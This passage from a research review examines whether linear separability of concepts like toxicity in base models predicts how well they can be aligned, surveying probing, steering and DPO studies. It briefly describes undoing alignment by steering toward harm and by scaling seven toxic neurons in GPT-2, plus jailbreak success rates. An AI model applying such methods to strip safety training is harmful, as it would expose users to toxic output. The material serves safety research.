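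The attitude of the text may matter as much as its subject. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so models trained on them also learned about the misaligned action. Those models still ended up far better aligned than the model trained on no text about AI. Sam and colleagues' rewritten web pages likewise name a harm and explain what is wrong with it. Such text might make a harm easier to separate without making the base model more likely to produce it. If so, developers could vary separability and harmful output independently, which the 4chan data doesn't allow, and see which better predicts the result of post-training.

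A probe also measures something different in each case. For toxicity, the texts used to fit the probe are examples of the behavior that developers want to prevent. For knowledge, the texts identify a subject. For a disposition such as honesty, a probe that separates documents about honest AI from documents about deceptive AI detects the topic of a text, which a model could represent perfectly whether or not it would deceive anyone itself. A relevant measure would need activations from when the model is choosing what to do, which probes for deception attempt to use.

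## Measurements of existing base models and checkpoints

Few groups can afford to pretrain models just to probe them, so most researchers have measured models that somebody else trained. This lets them study more and larger models, but they can't control the training data.

### One model at 360 points in its training

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2024) appears to be the earliest study to relate probe accuracy during pretraining to a later result. It used Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers saved 360 checkpoints, or copies of its weights, during pretraining. For each of five concepts, the researchers fitted a probe to the last-token activations of each of the 32 layers at every checkpoint, or 11,520 probes per concept.

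The truthfulness probes separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions. The toxicity probes used ToxiGen, as Li and colleagues later did. The privacy probes tested for privacy violations and the fairness probes for stereotypes. The robustness probes tested for random changes to the case of some letters, which have little to do with harm.

Accuracy rose early in pretraining for all five concepts and then fluctuated, with the best results in the middle layers. This is good evidence for the presence claim. But most of the 360 checkpoints therefore differ little in accuracy, so accuracy is of little use for predicting which of them would be easier to align.

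Qian and colleagues then built steering vectors from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added them to AmberChat, a version of the finished model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. The truthfulness vector raised AmberChat's score from 0.373 to 0.684, compared with 0.662 for a vector computed from AmberChat itself. A toxicity vector roughly halved AmberChat's toxic output with almost no effect on perplexity. They repeated the truthfulness experiment on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where the score rose from 0.458 to 0.646.

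The truthfulness vector had effects beyond truthfulness. It lowered the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 3.6%, but it reduced accuracy on MMLU from 36.6% to 33.6% and accuracy at recognizing stereotypes from 53.8% to 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

### What the checkpoint correlation measures

Qian and colleagues repeated the steering with vectors from several stages of pretraining. Vectors from checkpoints with higher probe accuracy improved AmberChat more, with a linear correlation they call relatively strong. This is the result closest to the claim that linear separability predicts how well a base model can be aligned.

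However, they used the checkpoints' vectors to steer the same AmberChat model every time, and never tried to align the checkpoints themselves. The correlation therefore shows that a checkpoint with accurate probes is a good source of steering vectors, but not whether that checkpoint would respond better to steering or fine-tuning.

A network's directions can also move during training, so a vector from an early checkpoint may point the wrong way in AmberChat even if it separates true from false statements well in that checkpoint. Steering each checkpoint with its own vector would remove this problem.

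The shape of the accuracy curve also affects the correlation. Suppose five checkpoints have probe accuracies of 60%, 80%, 81%, 79% and 80%, and their vectors give truthfulness scores of 0.40, 0.65, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.67. The correlation is 0.97, but without the first checkpoint it is −0.76. One undertrained checkpoint can therefore produce a strong correlation that is useless for choosing among the others, which are the only ones a developer would consider as a base model.

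An appendix comes nearer to testing the checkpoints. It uses proxy-tuning, which imitates fine-tuning by adjusting a model's scores for the next token:

$$s = s_{\text{checkpoint}} + (s_{\text{AmberChat}} - s_{\text{final base}})$$

If fine-tuning raised the score of the token "false" by 3 in the finished model, proxy-tuning adds 3 to that token's score in the checkpoint. Every checkpoint gets the same kind of adjustment, which is close to what a test of alignability requires. Some proxy-tuned checkpoints classified TruthfulQA statements better than AmberChat did. Qian and colleagues say the gains varied but don't relate their size to probe accuracy. They also measured whether the model could recognize true statements, which is close to what the probes measure, rather than whether it would produce them.

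A correlation across checkpoints may also hold for one training method and fail for another. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B, an open model, through safety training. At 20 checkpoints, it measured how often attacks succeeded and how closely the similarities among the model's activations matched a reference pattern. Under the study's own training method, attacks succeeded less often as the match improved, with an R² of 0.855. Late in training, the match worsened from 0.241 to 0.196 and attack success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. This is useful evidence because two quantities that were only drifting with time would not reverse together.

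DPO on the same data gave a very different result. Attack success rose from 24.5% to 36.6% while the similarity score stayed within a range of 0.003, so monitoring the score would not have revealed the decline in safety. The study is little direct evidence about base models, because the checkpoints come from post-training and the score isn't a probe, but it is a reason to test any internal measure under more than one alignment method.

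### Base models and their aligned versions

Comparing finished models avoids the problem of undertrained checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues found that their classifiers were nearly perfectly accurate on both base and chat models. They conclude from this that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that alignment connects these concepts to refusal.

Their results for chat models show that such a score is a poor guide to behavior. In a harder task, classifying prompts as ordinary, malicious or jailbreak, a linear classifier on an early layer was between 99.1% and 99.8% accurate for all seven chat models whose safety they also tested. Yet Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of the malicious requests, while Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 complied with 39%. Vicuna 7B, which other developers fine-tuned from the same base model as Llama 2 7B Chat, complied with 11%, and the base model's separability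 can't explain the difference between those two. This suggests that the choice of post-training can matter far more than anything a probe finds in the base model, though it doesn't refute the claim that separability predicts how well a base model can be aligned, since that claim assumes the same post-training for every model.

Zhou and colleagues found an internal measure that varied between chat models. They applied the logit lens to the middle layers and measured how consistently the same few tokens appeared across malicious prompts. In safer models, these tokens were often negative words or the start of a refusal. Across the seven models, this consistency had a correlation of −0.52 with compliance on plain malicious requests and −0.81 with compliance on jailbreaks. The first correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The measure also can't help a developer choose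 a base model, since the pattern did not appear in base models and seems to come from alignment.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison of base and aligned models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They took 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, so the two classes differ less in style than Zhou and colleagues' did. They gave both versions of each model the same tokens and fitted new probes at four depths. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across those depths.

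| Model | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 |

Alignment raised AUROC by 0.026 to 0.043 at every depth. Some of this increase may come from the input format, because the prompts used the aligned models' chat template, which appears rarely or never in base models' training data. Either way, most of the separability was present before alignment.

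A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, 0.846 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 and the best base result, 0.944, to about 2.2, so word counts alone achieve nearly two thirds of the separation. Word counts do much better on a more typical pair of datasets. Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.992 for separating AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Zhou and colleagues used AdvBench for part of their malicious prompts, so their near-perfect accuracy may be very weak evidence about the models.

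### Too little room to rank models

At their best depths, the three base models have AUROCs of 0.944, 0.944 and 0.943, too close for a developer to choose between them on that basis. The choice of layer affects AUROC far more than the choice of model, since it varies by 0.037 across the depths of OLMo 2 7B alone.

With 200 prompts in each class, an AUROC near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.012, many times the difference between these models. The effect on a test of the prediction claim can be estimated with the standard formula for noisy measurements:

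$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

Here σ_T is the true spread of separability across base models and σ_E is the measurement error. Suppose the true spread is 0.01 and the correlation between separability and alignability is really 0.8. With an error of 0.012, researchers would on average observe a correlation of about 0.51, and they would need some 16 base models before a value that size counted as statistically significant. With ten times as many prompts, the error would fall to about 0.004 and the observed correlation would be about 0.75, for which 8 models would be enough. (The loss would be somewhat smaller in practice, because all models are tested on the same prompts and share part of the error.)

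So the ceiling is partly a problem of sample size, and larger datasets cost little compared with pretraining. But if the true differences come from something irrelevant, such as how clearly a model represents individual alarming words, researchers need different prompts rather than more of them.

### Harder prompts

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured four base models on XSTest, whose prompts are designed so that counting words won't separate safe from unsafe. It contains 250 safe prompts that use alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and the matching unsafe one asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. He then applied the probes trained on XSTest to OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless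 prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The d′ values in the table again assume bell curves of equal width.

| Base model | XSTest AUROC | XSTest d′ | OR-Bench AUROC | OR-Bench d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 1.65 | 0.747 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 1.88 | 0.669 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 1.80 | 0.702 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 2.10 | 0.840 | 1.41 |
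| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.86 | 0.640 | 0.51 |

Base models differ more on harder prompts. The AUROC gap between the best and worst base model is 0.053 on XSTest and 0.171 on OR-Bench. Part of that increase occurs because AUROC is compressed near its maximum, but the gap in d′ also grows, from 0.45 to 0.79.

The two tests rank the models differently. Llama is second on XSTest and last on OR-Bench, while the math model goes from last to second. The rank correlation between the tests is only 0.2, and even that comes from the largest model ranking first on both. If separability were a stable property of a base model, two reasonable sets of prompts should give similar rankings.

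Two other explanations would be less damaging. The three smaller models score within 0.03 of each other on XSTest, which is about the uncertainty expected from 450 prompts, so their order may be partly noise. The OR-Bench scores also come from probes trained on XSTest, and Llama might separate the OR-Bench prompts well along a direction those probes didn't find. Fitting new probes on half of OR-Bench and testing them on the other half would show whether the ranking really changes or Llama's XSTest direction just transfers badly.

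Tsatsos also trained new probes on the developer's chat version of each model and on a reasoning version, made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's outputs. On XSTest, all eight later versions scored higher than their base models, by 0.003 to 0.052, which agrees with the comparison by Lee and colleagues. Differences between base models did not reliably persist in the later versions. Llama 3.1 8B and the two larger Qwen models had base scores from 0.899 to 0.931, but their chat versions scored 0.948, 0.951 and 0.948. The highest of these chat scores, by 0.003, belonged to the model with the lowest base score of the three. Instruction tuning seems to reduce the differences in separability that a base-model probe would detect. Tsatsos did not measure any model's behavior, so the study can't show whether the base scores predict safety.

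### Smaller models and wider layers

Including weaker models also widens the range. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) used probes to distinguish prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones, and tested them on emotions that were not in the training data. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in smaller ones. Teo et al. chose emotion because they judged it as abstract as safety and because their smallest models had no aligned versions to compare.

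In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend with summaries of scientific papers from six fields. They tested 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a Mistral model (24 billion). Within each family, the larger model separated the fields better. They tested harmful and harmless prompts only in chat models, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for harm in base models.

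One of their controls would be easy to adapt to harm. They masked the words most specific to each field, starting with the rarest, and measured separability again. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking level of 10%, but the other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50% or 60%. Masking alarming words this way would show which base models still separate harmful prompts by meaning.

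A trend in separability with model size is, by itself, weak evidence that separability predicts alignability. Developers know a model's size without fitting a probe, and larger models differ from smaller ones in almost every other ability. Greater width can also raise separability for purely geometric reasons, so Saglam and colleagues excluded fields with fewer papers than some of the models have dimensions. To be informative, a probe would have to predict differences in alignability between base models of the same size.

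Teo and colleagues also question whether more separability is desirable. They argue that attackers can exploit a clear linear direction for safety, since anyone with access to the activations can steer toward harm as easily as away from it. In their experiments, compressing an aligned model's activations into fewer dimensions made such attacks less effective. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights might therefore not want the most separable base model, even if it is the easiest to align.

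### Distance instead of accuracy

Qian and colleagues also estimated the statistical dependence between Amber's activations and the labels, using a distance-based measure that depends on the whole arrangement of the activations and not only on errors at a boundary. After probe accuracy leveled off and only fluctuated, this estimate kept rising through the rest of pretraining, although less steadily for toxicity. Later checkpoints may well differ in ways that probe accuracy does not reflect. Qian and colleagues did not test whether this rise makes steering or fine-tuning work better.

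*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the group that compared the three base and aligned pairs, has the most extensive data on finished models. It measures Cohen's d, which is essentially d′. For four aligned models from different families, d on held-out prompts ranged from 2.71 to 3.23, while probe accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 95.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest d, but Qwen2.5 7B had the highest accuracy. The 95% intervals for d overlap for every pair except Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, the highest and lowest of the four, so using d instead of accuracy clearly separated only those two. In a wider check of 14 models, a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, had the lowest d, at 1.69.

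These distances can't be used to choose a base model, because computing them requires the aligned model. The method searches for a direction along which the aligned model's activations vary much more than the base model's do.

*Skin-Deep* combines the distances from all layers into a fragility score, meant to predict how easily an aligned model will stop refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless data. The score gives more weight to later layers, and less to layers where the direction is close to one already known to control refusal. Because the score is a sum over layers, a model with 48 layers scores about one and a half times as high as a model with 32 layers and the same distances, so any ranking partly reflects the number of layers.

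Among the models that were safe to begin with, the one with the lowest fragility score also complied with the fewest harmful requests after the longest of these training runs. The test included at most seven models, so this match would occur by chance at least one time in seven. Greater separation raises the fragility score, so Lee and colleagues treat strong separation away from the known refusal direction as a warning sign, whereas Li and colleagues treat separability as an advantage. Both could be right, because the first view concerns how long alignment lasts and the second concerns how well it works initially.

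## Steering studies across concepts

Researchers can test whether separability makes steering work better by steering a single model toward dozens of concepts. If it does, steering should have a stronger effect for the more separable concepts. Studies of this kind mostly support that prediction, although the result depends on how researchers measure separability.

### Thirty-six behaviors in one chat model

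*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* covers 36 behaviors of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each dataset asks two-option questions about an AI assistant's conduct or personality, such as whether it would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The steering vector for each behavior is a difference of means, computed from 250 questions at layer 13 and tested on 500 others. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviors. A vector unrelated to the behavior would make the intended answer less likely about half the time.

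Behaviors with a larger d′ along the line through the class means had larger average steering effects and fewer backfires, and both correlations were statistically significant. The same was true of behaviors with higher directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each question's activation difference.

Averaging differences works better when they point in similar directions. Suppose one question gives the difference (1, 0) and another gives (−0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, but their average, (0.2, 0.4), has a length of only 0.45 and a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each of them. Adding this average moves both activations a short way in a direction that matches neither difference. If both differences were close to (1, 0), their average would be nearly as long as each of them and would work for both questions.

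Steering at a strength of 1 adds the whole vector, and inconsistent behaviors have shorter vectors, so they are steered less strongly. This could explain part of the correlation between consistency and effect size. The share of cases where steering backfires is better evidence because it depends on the direction of the model's change, not its size.

The thesis also compares vectors built from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. For the same behavior, these vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost unrelated. Yet behaviors that steered well with one type of vector usually steered well with the others, and many of the correlations between types exceeded 0.8. In this model, how well a behavior steers therefore seems to depend more on the behavior than on the prompts used to build the vector.

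### Six models and 38 datasets

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the comparison to six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses 26 datasets on personality, five on truthfulness and seven on safety, and treats each dataset at each layer as one observation. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability.

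| Model | All datasets | Personality | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Directional agreement did almost as well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82 across all datasets. A more complex measure, which estimates the fewest dimensions needed to keep the two classes separable, had correlations from 0.47 to 0.76.

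These correlations mix comparisons between concepts with comparisons between layers. If early layers have weak separation and weak steering for every concept, the correlation will be high even if separability doesn't predict which concepts steer better. The study therefore controls for layer by subtracting each layer's average from both quantities. The correlation across all models is still 0.74, so more separable concepts do tend to steer better at the same layer. Subtracting each dataset's average instead also gives 0.74, so layers with a higher ratio tend to steer better for the same concept. The rank correlation is 0.72 with the first control but only 0.56 with the second, so a few extreme layers may account for some of the linear relationship within concepts.

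The results for safety are the most relevant here and at least as strong as the others, but the analysis doesn't control for layer. A model with 32 layers provides up to 224 observations, but these cover only seven safety concepts, so differences between layers could explain much of the correlation.

The safety test also differs a lot from detoxification. Its datasets come from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering offensiveness, bias, physical health and other risks. Each steering vector is the average difference between the safe answer and a wrong one. Steering changes how strongly the model favors the correct option, which has more to do with recognizing what is safe than with avoiding harmful text.

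The choice of unit matters here too, because the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector. For the personality datasets, the full ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length alone in five of the six models. Directional agreement doesn't depend on length and still predicts steerability well. Both results suggest that the choice of unit doesn't fully explain the correlation.

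The study did not measure whether steering made the models' writing worse. A concept could respond strongly to steering even if changing it substantially reduced the model's abilities. These correlations therefore concern steerability and not alignability, which is defined by the trade-off between harm and ability.

### Accurate probes at layers where steering fails

Billa found that probes on Gemma-2-2B scored above 93% even at layers where steering had no effect, which is the main evidence that separability can be high where steering fails. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as days or months, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best. The gap was much smaller for arithmetic, where the increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

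The 93% is weaker evidence of separability than it looks. To build each vector, Billa compares prompts that share one chosen answer with all the other prompts in the family. For sequences, the two groups are 10 prompts with the answer "November" and 423 others. If the probe had to separate the same two groups, it could score 97.7% by always choosing the larger one. The same strategy would score 90% for geography and 88% for arithmetic.

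However, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a similar pattern using AUROC, which unbalanced classes don't inflate. The study covered truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.948 at layer 20. Steering along the difference of means, with a push a tenth of the activation's length, increased the true answer's log-likelihood lead over the best false answer by 0.455 at layer 10 but only 0.065 at layer 20. AUROC alone would therefore give a developer no reason to prefer layer 10.

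### Reaching the output

Billa explains such failures with an argument about the model's output. Let C(h) be the logit-lens scores for an activation h, which come from applying the model's output matrix to it. If this operation is roughly linear, then adding a steering vector d gives:

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering toward "France" therefore works only if "France" scores high in C(d) compared with other tokens. A direction can separate two classes perfectly without meeting this condition. Suppose the classes differ only in the first dimension of an activation, while the scores of the relevant words depend only on the second. A probe along the first dimension would be perfectly accurate, but moving activations in that direction would change none of those scores.

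The result was similar for even and odd numbers. The logit lens was 27% accurate at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B, yet steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target, "odd".

He tested the idea across concepts using 24 families of prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". Across these families, the logit lens's accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in the five models he tested. When this accuracy was high, steering also damaged predictions on unrelated prompts less, relative to its effect. Across his original families, which differ in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18. The measure may therefore work well only when the tests for different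 concepts are very similar.

Billa also concedes that a floor effect inflates the correlation. Many families have a logit-lens accuracy near zero and barely change under steering. They cluster in one corner of the plot, which raises the correlation even if the measure can't distinguish between concepts that do respond. When he kept only families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B, with 9 families left, and to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, with 12. These were too few families for either correlation to be statistically significant. In the other three models it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93.

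In Gemma-2-2B, the family closest to harm, "dangerous" against "safe", has an accuracy of zero and a steering effect of 0.001. The accuracy is zero because the correct word was never the top-scoring token for these prompts at any layer. The model may still have a concept of danger, and this accuracy measure is a poor test of whether developers could make its writing less dangerous.

The argument also leaves out the layers between the intervention and the output, which can convert a direction that the output matrix can't read into one that it can. This seems to happen in Billa's own test of refusal. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, he measured how well a refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. Across eight layers, separability correlated with the steering effect at 0.945, and steering already worked at the middle layer. At layer 13, where separation was perfect, subtracting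 the direction made the model comply with requests it had refused. Separability and the steering effect both rise with depth, which accounts for some of the correlation, but ordinary separability was a good guide to where steering works in this case.

The layers where steering works may depend on the type of behavior. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering for truthfulness was strongest in the first half of Llama's layers, while steering for sentiment was strongest at the last layer they tried. They measured sentiment by the next word, as Billa does for his concepts, but truthfulness by the likelihood of whole answers. Toxicity also develops over a whole continuation, so what the output matrix can decode at a given layer may matter less for toxicity than for one-word answers.

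### The best probe is rarely the best steering direction

Even at a layer where steering works, the direction that detects a concept best may not be the one that changes it best. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a series of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, Σ describes how activations vary within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot within the classes, as a good probe should, but as λ grows it approaches the plain difference of means. In the earlier example, the class means differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 4. The first dimension gets 64 times as much weight as the second at λ = 0, but the weights are nearly equal at λ = 1,000.

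Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions with their side effects held equal, because a direction could otherwise look better just by disturbing the model more. They measured the side effect as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. At the main layer of each model, the best probe directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the directions that steered best were much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means.

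They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each of the three models, for both concepts. Steering favored directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations. In 55 of those, the range of directions about equally good for probing didn't overlap with the range about equally good for steering. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent, but the result is very consistent.

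The evidence is less clear about which direction steers best. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 27% to 56%. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

Most of the pattern fits a simple model in which only the part of a push along the difference of means changes behavior. The directions at the probe end of the series had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and they allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard before reaching the same side effect. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as hard, the effect would be 0.3 × 1.4, or 42% of what the difference of means achieves. This calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations at the main layers.

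If researchers steer each base model along its probe's weights, one model may seem less alignable than another only because its probe direction lies further from its difference of means.

### Which kind of separation predicts steering

These findings seem to conflict. How well the difference of means separates a concept's classes predicts how well that concept can be steered, but the difference of means steers well even though a probe separates the classes better.

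The conflict disappears when comparisons between concepts are separated from comparisons between directions for the same concept. When researchers steer each concept along its own difference of means, a large d′ along that direction indicates that the examples differ in a consistent way, so one vector suits most of them. Within a single concept, a probe can separate the classes better by relying on dimensions that vary little, even if the class means hardly differ there or later layers don't use those dimensions. In those cases, the extra accuracy has no effect on steering.

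The distance between class means along the steered direction, relative to the spread (d′), is therefore a better predictor of steering than whether some boundary can separate the classes. Li and colleagues' 4chan study and most measurements of existing models measure separability by a boundary instead. For comparing base models, d′ along the difference of means looks like a better choice. It also avoids two problems discussed earlier: accuracy levels off near 100%, and the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks as models get wider.

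### From concepts to base models

These studies mostly compare concepts within one model, and a correlation across concepts may not hold across base models. Suppose three concepts have separability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and steerability scores of 4, 5 and 6 in model A. In model B, the same concepts have separability scores of 2, 3 and 4 and steerability scores of 1, 2 and 3. Separability and steerability correlate perfectly within each model, but every concept is more separable and less steerable in model B than in model A.

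Some evidence suggests that the correlations mostly reflect the concepts and the prompts, which would be the same for every base model. Billa used logit-lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B to predict steering effects in two other models. The correlations were 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, almost as high as the 0.90 and 0.91 he got from those models' own scores. If one model's scores predict another's steerability this well, they can't contain much information about how the two models differ. *Signatures of Steerability* also cites earlier work in which steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model.

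Billa reports averages across 23 concept families for five Pythia base models, which allows a rough comparison between the models.

| Parameters | Average peak logit-lens accuracy | Average steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 0.037 |

Accuracy rises steadily with model size, but the steering effect doesn't. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4, or −0.2 without the smallest model. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the concepts have little to do with harm. Still, the correlation of about 0.9 across concepts doesn't hold across these models.

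The other three studies use only instruction-tuned models, and Sadeghi and Becker warn that base models may behave differently. Their results also suggest that models may differ more in how they respond to steering than in what a probe can detect. They fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models and used these maps to transfer probes and steering vectors. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and they kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Imperfect maps may explain some of this loss. If base models also differ more in their response to steering than in separability, separability will be less useful for predicting which ones respond well to steering.

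Steerability also depends on how consistently a model produces a behavior, which separability doesn't measure. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward saying they didn't know the answer to a factual question. Steering raised the rate of such replies by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model nearly always repeated the same wrong answer. Two base models with equally separable toxicity could likewise differ in steerability if one wrote toxic text much more consistently than the other.

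## What fine-tuning does with separable concepts

SFT and DPO change a model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations, so the steering results don't automatically apply to them. Yet Li and colleagues found their clearest reversal with DPO. The proposal therefore needs an explanation of why a clearer representation of toxicity should help fine-tuning.

### A learning argument

The simplest reason comes from a theorem about the perceptron, one of the first learning algorithms. The perceptron classifies an activation x as toxic if w · x is positive and as harmless otherwise. It starts with w = 0. After each mistake, it adds x to w if the text was toxic and subtracts x if it was harmless. Suppose no activation is longer than R, and some boundary through the origin separates the classes with a margin γ, so that every activation lies on the correct side, at least γ from the boundary.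 Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points toward the toxic side.

Each mistake raises w · u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w · u is at least kγ. Each mistake also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the perceptron errs only when the correction does not already point the same way as w. The length of w is therefore at most R√k. Since w · u can't exceed the length of w:

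$$k\gamma \le R\sqrt{k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

With R = 10 and a margin of γ = 0.5, the perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes in any number of dimensions. Doubling the margin to 1 lowers the limit to 100. Two base models with perfectly accurate probes could therefore need very different numbers of corrections.

The bound is only an upper limit, and it requires perfect separation, which a single mislabeled text can rule out. More fundamentally, it applies to learning to recognize harm, not to learning to act on that recognition. A base model that recognizes toxicity perfectly may still continue a hateful post with more hate, possibly because it recognizes what kind of post it is. Post-training has to teach the model to use that recognition to choose different words, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many examples that takes.

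Gradient descent itself provides a more relevant argument, at least for a single layer. Suppose the layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output. One training step with learning rate η changes W by −ηghᵀ. For another text with activation h′, the layer's output then changes by:

$$-\eta\, g\,(h \cdot h')$$

The correction therefore spreads to other texts in proportion to the dot product of their activations with those of the corrected text. Suppose a training step corrects a toxic text with activations (2, 0). Another toxic text at (1.8, 0.3) has a dot product of 3.6 with it, so it receives a large share of the correction. A harmless text at (0.2, 1) has a dot product of 0.4 and receives a ninth as much. In a different base model, the harmless text might be at (1.2, 1), with a dot product of 2.4, and receive two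 thirds as much. A linear boundary separates the toxic texts from the harmless one in both models, but the training step affects the harmless text six times as much in the second. Including harmless examples in the training data would cancel some of this effect.

DPO also has a more direct connection to steering. *MetaSteer* (2026) considers the gap in log-probability between a preferred next token a and a rejected one b:

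$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h$$

Here h is the final activation, and the two u vectors are the tokens' rows in the output matrix. Moving h along their difference is the most efficient way to widen the gap, and a steering vector could also do this. If the differences point in similar directions across the training pairs, DPO acts roughly like steering along one direction. This is a local approximation, and when comparing whole replies, the formula is exact only at the first token where they differ. A probe may miss this direction because it comes from the words the model should prefer or avoid, rather than from a boundary between toxic and harmless inputs.

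### What DPO changed in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron's key vector determines which activations trigger it, and the neuron then adds its value vector to the activation. The researchers trained a toxicity probe to 94% accuracy on Jigsaw comments and selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's weights. When they applied the output matrix to these vectors, several raised the scores of curse words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

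DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. It barely changed the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift that moved the activations out of the region that triggers the toxic neurons. To undo the alignment, Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no rise in perplexity.

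This supports the proposal insofar as DPO relied on structure from pretraining and moved activations much as steering does. It also shows a drawback similar to the one Teo and colleagues warn of, because the toxic structure remained available to anyone who could edit the weights.

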